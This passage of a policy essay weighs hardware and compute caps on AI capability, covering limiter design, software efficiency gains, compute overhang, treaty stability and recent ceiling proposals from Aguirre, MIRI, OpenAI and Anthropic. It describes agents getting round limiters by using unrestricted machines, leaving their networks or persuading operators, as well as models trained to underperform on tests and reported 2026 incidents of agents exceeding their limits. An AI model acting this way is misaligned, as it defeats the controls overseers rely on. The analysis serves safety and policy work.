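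For example, an agent might compare three ways to run a simulation. It would take one day on the agent's own chip at full speed, a day and a half on an unrestricted machine on the same network, and ten days on its own chip at the capped speed. The limiter rules out the first option, so an agent whose only goal is to finish the job quickly would choose the unrestricted machine. It may have represented the limiter only as a slow chip. Training the agent to leave its limiter alone would not necessarily prevent this, because it hasn't touched the limiter.

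Companies behave in the same way. Wanting to sell chips was enough to make Nvidia design some that fell below an American export threshold, whether or not it wanted China to have powerful AI.

The Alignment Forum's copy of *nearest unblocked* lists conditions under which the problem should recur. The system must be searching for options that meet some criterion, and there must be too many options for its makers to describe all those close to a banned one. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition. If a program may not play in the centre, its makers can check every other square and confirm that none of them works like the centre. Nobody can do that for all the ways to get a calculation done. The makers must also be unable to state exactly what they value, since otherwise they could forbid every bad option at once.

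As a remedy, the article suggests listing what the system may do rather than what it may not. A limited agent would have a short list of machines, accounts and tools it may use, and everything else would be closed to it. Such a list is safer than a list of bans, but it makes the agent less useful, and each addition may open a way past the limiter that nobody has thought about.

It may be right to object that sensible developers won't build an agent that pursues a fixed goal at full strength and then patch it whenever it misbehaves. An agent that understood the purpose of the cap would also avoid similar ways around it. But a hardware limiter is itself such a patch, because it takes away one resource and leaves the agent's goal unchanged.

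### The circuit that listened to the radio

Even a process with no mind can find an unblocked route. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to do without one, so he gave the circuits only ten transistors and a board of switches that could connect them in any combination.

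A computer program tested many arrangements on the real board, kept the ones that scored best, and recombined them to make new ones. The target was an oscillation of 25,000 cycles per second. Ten transistors connected at random are extremely unlikely to oscillate, so in early trials no arrangement scored well enough to build on. Layzell therefore also gave points for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

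Ten of the 20 runs produced genuine oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly but did not oscillate steadily. They seemed to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers that stayed stable for the two thousandths of a second each test lasted. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

The radio circuits scored well despite failing at the task, largely because Layzell had rewarded strong signals of any kind. People often tell this as the story of a circuit that found a cleverer solution than its makers had imagined, but the scoring explains the result better. A limiter's makers face a similar risk, because they want to limit ability but measure operations or bytes.

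The experiment also shows how much of the surroundings a search can use. In earlier work, Layzell found circuits that depended on the oscilloscope used to measure them and stopped working when he unplugged it. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that simulations can't reproduce such discoveries, since a simulation contains only the interactions its author thought to include. By the same reasoning, passing every test in simulation shows only that a limiter can withstand the failures its designers imagined.

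An agent running on an AI chip has much less freedom than these circuits had. The program rearranged the hardware itself, and nothing held the transistors to their normal range of behaviour. Commercial chips force each component into a few predictable states, partly to prevent such surprises. The comparison therefore applies better to an agent's wider surroundings, such as its network, its tools and the people it talks to, than to the chip.

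### Agents under test in 2026

Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed several incidents in which agents under test acted outside their authorised limits. Those limits were set in software and networks, not hardware, so the incidents are not evidence that an agent can defeat a device on its own chip. They also don't show what an agent held at human level could do, because these agents weren't held to that level, and some current agents may be better than most people at breaking into computers.

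They do matter for confinement, which every limiter needs, because an agent that leaves its intended network may reach a machine without a limiter.

### Outside the agent's reach

A program that can't hold a conversation, find another computer or divide work among copies will stay under its cap indefinitely, but it would do little harm without one. The abilities that make an agent worth limiting, such as planning, persuading and using computers, are largely the ones that would help it get past the limiter. People have all of these abilities, so an agent capped at human level could have them too.

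The limiter is therefore safer the further it is from anything the agent can influence. A chip made without the extra arithmetic units is well protected, because the agent can't persuade anyone to switch on units that don't exist, though it might persuade someone to buy a second machine. A licence that a regulator renews is more exposed, because the agent could persuade people to raise the cap. Even if the regulator refused all contact with the agent, the agent could still influence the application for a higher limit, because the operator who writes it also reads the agent's messages.

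## Why use a limiter that will not last?

Better software wears a cap out within a few years, and operators or agents may get round it sooner. A measure like that can still be worth having, just as a spare tyre that is good for 50 miles is worth having if the garage is 20 miles away. The case for a limiter as a stopgap rests on four premises:

- A dangerously capable agent could arrive soon.
- A lasting remedy, meaning a reliable way to make such agents safe, isn't ready.
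- A limiter would delay the danger.
- People would use the delay to finish the remedy.

Even if all four are true, the limiter succeeds only if it holds for longer than the remedy takes.

### Is the danger near and the remedy unfinished?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement says that the companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI may advance faster than anyone can understand or control it. The signatories know the technology well, but they also benefit if it seems powerful. Not all of them want a slowdown. One Google employee thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic.

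*How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the group members' median estimates for AI that fully automates software engineering fall between 2027 and 2030. The members are confident that developers should slow down sharply by then, but they disagree about whether to start now. Timing matters more for a limiter than for a permanent rule, because a limiter can wear out before it is needed. If the danger is ten years away, a five-year limiter fitted today will fail too early.

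In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but are less sure how much this would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be. They therefore want measures that would have little downside if the danger never came. A strict human-level cap does not fit that aim because it gives up a lot of useful work. Developing a limiter without switching it on would fit it better.

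The second premise is easier to accept. Nobody has worked out how to build an agent that reliably accepts correction, but the lasting remedy needn't solve that problem completely. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) calls for a slowdown to allow time for checks against secret development, independent assessment of dangerous abilities and joint monitoring of incidents. Governments could probably set these up sooner than researchers could solve alignment, so a limiter meant only to cover the time that takes could be much less durable.

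*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the time needed for safety research with the time gained. The model covers the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Without safety research, the monthly risk of losing control would end up 57 times as high as the permitted ceiling, so research would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If a developer put all its compute into safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months and the full reduction at least 17.2 months.

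In this scenario, the developer can delay for only 12 months before a rival catches up. That is too short for the safety research, but the research can also continue during the 18 months of development, which gives it 30 months in all. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would need more than 34 months and miss the deadline. Gan fitted the figures to the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

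### How fast would the cap have to fall?

To keep agents' abilities from rising, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap on hardware as software becomes more efficient. Suppose the remedy takes five years. If software becomes 6 times as efficient each year, developers will end up getting 6⁵, or 7,776, times as much out of each operation, so regulators would have to cut the allowed compute about 7,800-fold. If it becomes only 3 times as efficient each year, the cut would be 3⁵, or about 240-fold.

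Here is what that would mean for a limit on training runs that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Years from the start | Cap if software improves 3-fold a year | Cap if it improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

At the start, exceeding the cap would take about 3,800 H100s running at peak speed for a month. After five years at the faster rate, one H100 could exceed it in 15 days. Inspectors have some chance of finding 3,800 chips in one place, but they can't watch every chip, so the cap gets harder to enforce as it falls.

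A fixed cap can also last five years if it is strict enough at the beginning. It has to satisfy

k > g^R

where k is how many times below the danger line the cap starts, g is the yearly gain in efficiency and R is the number of years the remedy takes. With g = 6 and R = 5, the cap has to start 7,800 times below the line, which is needlessly strict for most of the five years. If the remedy takes two years longer than expected, the cap should have been another 36 times stricter.

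Regulators also don't know g. If they assume it is 3 and it is actually 6, the cap will be 32 times too high after five years, which is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the faster rate. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. An expert panel would meet regularly to make these adjustments, and would leave a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The European Commission can update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval, which sets a precedent for quick revision.

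A falling cap needn't make a limited agent worse, because better software makes up for the lost compute. Other programs, such as weather forecasting, don't become six times as efficient every year, so a cap on a chip's overall speed would eventually slow forecasts almost 7,800-fold. Regulators would therefore have to apply the falling cap only to AI work, which a chip can't easily detect.

Chatham House advises against relying on hardware alone. It recommends combining compute thresholds with checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud and restrictions on what those users can request, since getting round all three is harder than getting round one.

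### Would anyone use the time?

In Gan's scenario, a developer that goes ahead at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its research compute to safety, the chance falls to 15%. But if safety research produces nothing, a rule that slows development by restricting research compute raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer with each dangerous model.

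The benefit also depends on whether the lessons carry over to stronger models. If only half the knowledge from the start of the period still applies at the end, the same pause leaves a 31% chance of catastrophe rather than 15%. This is a serious concern for a limiter, because researchers would learn mostly from agents under the cap and then have to apply what they learned to agents above it.

A company that can't train a larger model may also prefer to spend the time serving customers. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into safety, society's resilience or wider use of existing AI. Wider use may be valuable, but it may not bring the remedy closer.

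Making companies do safety research is hard because much research improves both safety and ability. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of anything they count as safety research. A company that used its safety research allowance to make its models more capable would then pay for the work but share the benefits with its competitors.

### What happens when the cap comes off?

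A limit may cause problems later. While it holds, chips and techniques accumulate that nobody may fully use, and lifting it makes them all available at once. Researchers call this a compute overhang. For example, an H100 that a licence holds to the speaking-pace cap keeps its full capability. When the licence changes, the chip can run 2,500 times as fast the same day, with several years of better software ready to run on it.

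Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quantifies the danger. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint American and Chinese pause, under which the world would keep building chips. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about 5 times as fast. At that rate, the explosion would be 25 (5²) times as fast as without the pause if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 (5⁴) times as fast if it broke down in 2040. In the 2040 case, a process that would have taken a year would take less than a day.

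*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, observes that general capabilities tend not to improve in large, sudden leaps. But developers have so far increased compute gradually, so this pattern is weak evidence about what would happen after a 2,500-fold increase in an afternoon.

An overhang could even reduce the risk, because a developer that resumes with more compute spends less time at each dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. That result assumes the danger of advancing is proportional to speed. If moving twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, the pause could do harm.

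The usual reply is to lift the cap in stages. Regulators could undo a 7,800-fold cut in four steps of a little under tenfold each, testing agents after every step. At six months per step, this would take two years, during which software might improve another 36-fold. Regulators should therefore count software improvements as part of each step and raise the hardware cap by less.

Staged release is a good answer if the regulators are still in charge, but it doesn't help if a treaty collapses or somebody publishes a way round the device. Forethought therefore leans towards stopping the growth of hardware first and letting ability rise slowly through software. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily than chips do, and that smaller models may have to reason in a form people can't read. But governments could add chips later if the approach failed, whereas nobody would want to destroy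 existing data centres. For a limiter, the same reasoning favours chips that lack the extra circuits over fast chips with a lock.

### A cap that looks safer than it is

A required safeguard may also make people careless. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute discusses a bill on emergency shutdown controls. He fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies would meet the official requirement and stop there instead of competing to be safer.

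A limiter is especially prone to this because it gradually loses its effect with no visible sign. The chip still passes every inspection after the agents running on it have become far more capable.

Regulators could deal with this by publishing an expiry date for the cap. Nobody knows how fast software will improve, so a cautious regulator would choose the earlier of the plausible dates. For the 100-fold cut calculated above, the cap would then expire after 2.6 years rather than 4.2. Regulators should also regularly test the best agent that fits under the cap, and bring the date forward if it does too well.

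The tests are the weak point because, as the designers of FlexHEG warned, a company could train its agent to do badly on them. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the agent extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's research records for signs of cheating. An expiry date at least doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### Losing ground to those without one

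The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* calls a slowdown confined to American companies a "unilateral handicap". The handicap may be smaller than it looks, because Chinese developers build on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without that work. For instance, they train their models on the answers of American ones, and can buy the same training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' compute or research methods would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

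The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. A year might be enough to set up inspections, but it's well short of the five years in the example above. A longer delay is possible only if other countries adopt the cap too and there is some way to check that they have.

Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement could be stable. Suppose that each of two rivals values winning the AI race at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and values losing or a catastrophe at nothing. Suppose also that whoever breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If p is the chance of catastrophe, cheating is worth

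0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − p) = 1.125 × (1 − p)

while keeping the agreement is worth 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 11%. (This is a simplified version of their calculation, which put the figure at about 10%.) The conclusion depends on what the rivals believe about p, so a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still want to cheat.

An agreement may also weaken with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a pause in which two sides stop advancing but keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a side that secretly resumes can catch up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. With less time to respond, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefits of the agreement.

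| Conditions in Gan's example | How long cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Standard monitoring cost | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Half the monitoring cost | 31.8 months |
| Twice the monitoring cost | Never |

None of these comes close to five years. The figures depend on assumed costs and values, but the mechanism is plausible. Putting a limiter on every chip might delay failure, because anyone trying to cheat would first have to defeat thousands of devices. Very cheap monitoring would also help.

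Verification is also far from ready. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an arrangement that wouldn't require trust, in which the parties would jointly control new chips and share knowledge of where all the existing ones are. Locating all the existing chips would be difficult, given how many are already missing from public records.

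Political support is uneven. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, but that President Trump opposes pacing and could veto a bill. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A puts the chance of it or something similar happening at 5–20%.

### Powers that outlive their purpose

A government that can slow every AI chip has great power and may not want to give it up. Thierer calls a government kill switch over information systems "extraordinarily dangerous" if somebody abuses it. American politicians proposed an "internet kill switch" in 2010 but abandoned the idea, partly for fear that it could threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

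A uniform cap on compute is harder to abuse than most alternatives. The AI Futures Project points out that such a cap applies equally to every leading company, whereas rules based on experts' judgements of risk let a government punish a company it dislikes. But exemptions and individual licences would bring that problem back.

Two common safeguards are sunset clauses, under which a power ends on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and shared control. In Aarne and Petrie's design, every member of a small group of major states or blocs must sign any change to the chips' rules. A majority can extend the existing rules, so no single member can extract concessions by threatening to let them expire. Aarne and Petrie also suggest always allowing some computing, such as any work on a small enough cluster, and putting the device only in specialised AI chips, not in people's phones.

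When the rules on these chips expire without renewal, the chips lock, whereas a government loses its power when an ordinary sunset clause expires. Locking by default is safer against a dangerous agent but worse against an abusive government, which could shut down other people's computers by refusing to sign new rules. A guaranteed minimum helps with both, because an expired chip could fall back to a low speed instead of stopping or running without limits.

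Unanimity has a similar problem. It prevents one state from imposing new restrictions on the others, but if lifting the cap also requires every state's consent, one state can make the cap permanent. The rules should probably require different majorities for tightening, extending and lifting the cap.

### When to lift it

A temporary measure with no exit condition tends either to end when people get tired of it or to never end. An exit condition has to specify what researchers must show, who decides whether they have shown it, and what happens if they never do.

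Researchers would have to run somewhat stronger agents on a few confined machines and show that the remedy works on them. Good behavior under the cap isn't enough evidence, because the decision concerns agents above it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends checkpoints where developers must make an affirmative safety case before they continue, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that the next stage is safe.

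The condition also needs a number for the acceptable risk, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A went ahead, according to Rodriguez and Cox. To be 95% confident that an agent tries to remove its limiter in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, researchers would need about 3,000 tasks in a row without an attempt. The result would apply only to similar tasks, and only if the agent didn't behave better because it recognised a test.

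The operators shouldn't be the judges, because they profit from a higher cap and read the agent's messages every day. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority. The AI Futures Project would combine estimates from several outside assessors with the same access as employees, so that no single assessor decides. It warns that companies would still pressure the assessors.

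The hardest part is deciding what to do if the remedy never arrives. If regulators promise to keep the risk below a ceiling, they can't also promise a date for lifting the cap. In Gan's scenario, the delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If regulators promise a date instead, they have to lift the cap then, however dangerous the agents still are.

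They could compromise by setting a review date after which the cap continues only if a majority renews it. But renewing the cap can't keep it effective. On the 6-fold schedule, after five years a single chip can exceed the training cap in about two weeks. Well before then, governments would have to decide whether to restrict chip production and AI research as well, or accept the risk and begin raising the cap.

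## Who has proposed ceilings on AI, and on what terms?

Calls to cap AI used to come mainly from outside the companies that build it. That was changing by October 2026, when Newton reported on a Berkeley conference of AI executives, officials and non-profit leaders in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026). Several speakers said it might be necessary to limit how intelligent future systems become. They gave few details, and the conference's rules kept Newton from naming them. He added that nobody could yet enforce such a limit. Eight weeks later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both published their own proposals on the same day.

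A proposal for a ceiling needs to specify what is capped, at what value, who enforces the cap and under what condition it would be lifted. Most proposals leave out at least one of these. None would use hardware to limit agents to human-level abilities, although one would build much higher limits into chips.

### Aguirre's two caps

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes two hard limits on the computation AI can use. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, wants governments to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and above all to prevent superintelligence. One limit would cap the total computation behind any output of an AI model at 10²⁷ FLOP, which in March 2025 was more than any existing system had used. The other would cap the system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both figures.

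The second limit is closer than the first to a capability limiter because it restricts an agent while it runs, but it is very high. Reaching it would take 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The limit is 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain. If the chips never sat idle, Mistral Large 3 could produce 1.2 billion tokens a second under this cap, as much as about 240 million people talking at once.

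Aguirre wants to stop a runaway to superintelligence, not to hold machines at human level. He concedes that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent general AI strong enough to cause serious disruption. He relies on liability to address that risk. A company whose system was highly autonomous, general and capable would have to pay for any harm the system did, even without proof of negligence, and its executives could in some cases face criminal charges. The company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it could guarantee control.

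This might solve part of the problem with operators. A small computing budget would count as evidence that a system is weak, so a company could want a limiter to prove that it qualifies for the lighter rules.

Governments would enforce the caps wherever AI systems run. A standards body would first define how to count operations, and developers would report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP of total computation or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the speed of about 1,000 H100s. The United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence, and then reach an agreement with other countries.

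Chips would do much of the checking. Aguirre describes licences for a set amount of work, speed limits, and lists of the other chips that each chip may communicate with. Such a list can also limit speed, since a closed group of 100,000 H100s can't exceed 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Chips could also provide proof of their location. If a chip returns a signed message within two thousandths of a second, it can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

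Aguirre thinks current chips already have the hardware for a first version. That seems optimistic, at least for the communication lists, because Ansari's survey rates networking limits inside the chip as speculative.

The caps have no end date. Aguirre says people may one day choose to build controllable general AI, but only with a deep scientific understanding of it and after a worldwide discussion. He also expects the caps to become less effective over time. He cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and warns that a cap wouldn't be useful for very long if the best AI systems improved as quickly.

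Software may have improved faster. If its efficiency grew 6-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it rose about 23-fold between March 2025 and December 2026. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would then have to be about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to be as strict now as it was when he proposed it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI proposed far lower limits in November 2025 in a draft international agreement, which it now promotes as Plan S. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility. A coalition led by the United States and China would verify compliance by tracking chips and checking how they are used.

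A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a thousandth of Aguirre's. DeepSeek's 2024 training run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have exceeded it, so developers could no longer train even a model of that generation in the same way. People could still use existing models that are considered safe.

The two main thresholds work well together as long as software doesn't improve. Sixteen H100s, the largest unregistered cluster, would need about two years at peak speed to do 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cheat couldn't use them to break the training limit quickly. But after three years of 6-fold annual improvement in software, 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP would produce an equally good model, and the same 16 chips could do that in under four days. This explains why the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

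The treaty would do little to restrain an agent that already exists. At two bytes per parameter, Mistral Large 3 needs 17 H100s, one more than an unregistered cluster may have. If engineers round each parameter to one byte, it needs nine.

MIRI would keep the agreement in force until developers could build superintelligence without risking catastrophe. It acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

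### A cap on research

On 18 November 2026, two members of the AI Futures Project made a more modest proposal. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would limit the share of an AI company's computing power that can be used to make AI more capable. It suggests a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027.

This might be a large change. The imaginary company in their example uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, which includes safety. Much of the 64% would have to move to the other two uses.

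A company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, and then use AI systems and staff to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish each category's share, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases are borderline, but think the exact definition matters little as long as no loophole allows large gains.

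Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research computing 4.3-fold. But if the company's total computing power tripled every year, its researchers would have as much as before the cut within 16 months. This is consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, so they want governments to use the time the cap provides to set up a longer-lasting but still temporary regime, either Plan A or Plan S. They also say they aren't very confident in any one detail, having published quickly because they consider the situation urgent.

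Companies could adopt the cap voluntarily, and lawmakers could later require it. Larsen and Dean argue that almost any plan to slow AI would benefit from the audited disclosures. A slowdown has to reduce an input to development, such as computing power or labour, or make developers use it less efficiently. A company could use unreported computers to evade either kind of rule.

The plan uses no special hardware, so the auditor depends on the company's logs. Chips that signed records of their own work, as FlexHEG chips would, could make those logs harder to fake.

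The plan also doesn't limit any agent. In a second example, where 20% of computing power goes to capabilities, the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company could then run 2.7 times as many copies of its current agents, each as capable as before. A human-level limiter, by contrast, would weaken the agents but leave researchers free to work on better ones.

### Limits relative to people

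In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: the limits should change over time, and developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of thresholds.

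Altman and Brockman do not give a number for the ceiling or say who would enforce it. In a post on X, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

According to NDTV Profit, they think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, which is a broader reason for a limit than the usual one. If so, removing the ceiling would be justified only if alignment were solved and people could also follow what the system was doing.

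Altman would let the limits rise as confidence in safety increases and "as human capabilities grow". It isn't clear how to measure human capabilities. If they include what people can do with AI tools, better AI would itself raise the limits on AI, but if they don't, they may hardly grow.

The ceiling would also be above human level. Altman wrote that society will have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, which assumes that AI will be smarter.

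OpenAI has commercial reasons to want its rivals to be under the same limits. In September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and it says it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

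### Perplexity as the yardstick

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives the argument in detail.

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its perplexity, testers take text that the model has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

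log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. Better predictions lower this average, which would be zero if the model gave every right token a probability of 100%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average, here about 2.15, so the predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

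Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, measured on the company's internal code. The middle column below shows each figure as a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
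| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, set by perplexity and other measurements, and on what they would have to achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking the reasoning a model writes out for signs of trouble. He doesn't give a value for the limit, but he expects important new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants shared rules for testing models in that range by the time anyone first uses one. He thinks AI systems could produce an "avalanche" of improvements in pre-training as soon as 2027, which may leave little time to agree.

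This is a better exit condition for a temporary ceiling than most, because it specifies something that researchers must build. A limit on perplexity also has an important advantage over a compute cap, because better algorithms don't loosen it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI blogger thezvi quotes an employee of the testing organisation METR who, speaking personally, makes much the same point.

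Perplexity misses everything that happens after pre-training. The test scores each prediction of a fixed text, so the model can't write out its reasoning first, and the score leaves out the gains from longer reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges this and says the effect on capabilities is drastic.

According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. If governments had banned anything noticeably better than GPT-4 on this measure in 2023, GPT-5.2 might still have been allowed.

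A cap on total computation counts reasoning but barely limits it in practice. A week of reasoning at speaking pace takes Mistral Large 3 about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, one four-billionth of Aguirre's cap.

Companies' scores are also difficult to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose the negative logarithms for a page add up to 100. If one company's model divides the page into 125 tokens, it scores 0.80. If another company's model predicts the page equally well but divides it into 115 longer tokens, it scores 0.87. A company could therefore switch to longer tokens to stay on the permitted side of a limit. Dividing by the number of characters would prevent this, but companies could still train on different data or make a model predict the test text badly on purpose.

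Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, since some of what people write is unpredictable. If that floor were 0.60, GPT-4's improvement of 0.08 over GPT-3.5 would have closed about a fifth of the gap to it. The same improvement from 0.76 would close half. Pachocki expects that smaller gains near the floor will mean larger leaps in intelligence, so regulators would have to set their thresholds closer and closer together without knowing where the floor is.

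Even with a perfect measurement, the limit's value would be partly a guess. thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki says much the same about past thresholds.

A chip that only counts operations couldn't enforce a perplexity limit, because perplexity is a property of the model. A FlexHEG that tested models during training might be able to, and perplexity would be easier to measure than most abilities. But a developer could still train the model to do badly on the test.

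### Amodei asks for a law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the second part of his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on the same day as OpenAI's statement. OpenAI asked for shared industry standards, whereas Amodei asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he thinks self-regulation isn't enough because one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

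His law would apply only to frontier AI companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new model or using it internally, not only when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

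Two of his principles work as ceilings. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could extend, before using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one. Safety work would be exempt. Staff could keep using the older model in the meantime, so the rule would slow AI's contribution to AI research without stopping it.

The other is a limit on ability, which Amodei prefers to a cap on computing power, according to Diario TI. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety and security. He doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

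This approach avoids the main weakness of a compute cap, measuring the wrong thing, but it depends entirely on the tests. It also assumes that enough safety work can make a model beyond each threshold acceptable. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the assumption is wrong, companies could meet every threshold and still build something nobody can control.

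Amodei relies mainly on the rules for companies, but he also wants export controls on chips and limits on Chinese access to data centres. He opposes a complete halt. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying that stopping or pausing development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

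Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety hadn't improved enough by then. He called six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But WPXI also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace continues, Anthropic can make about as much progress in six weeks as it made in three months at the earlier rate.

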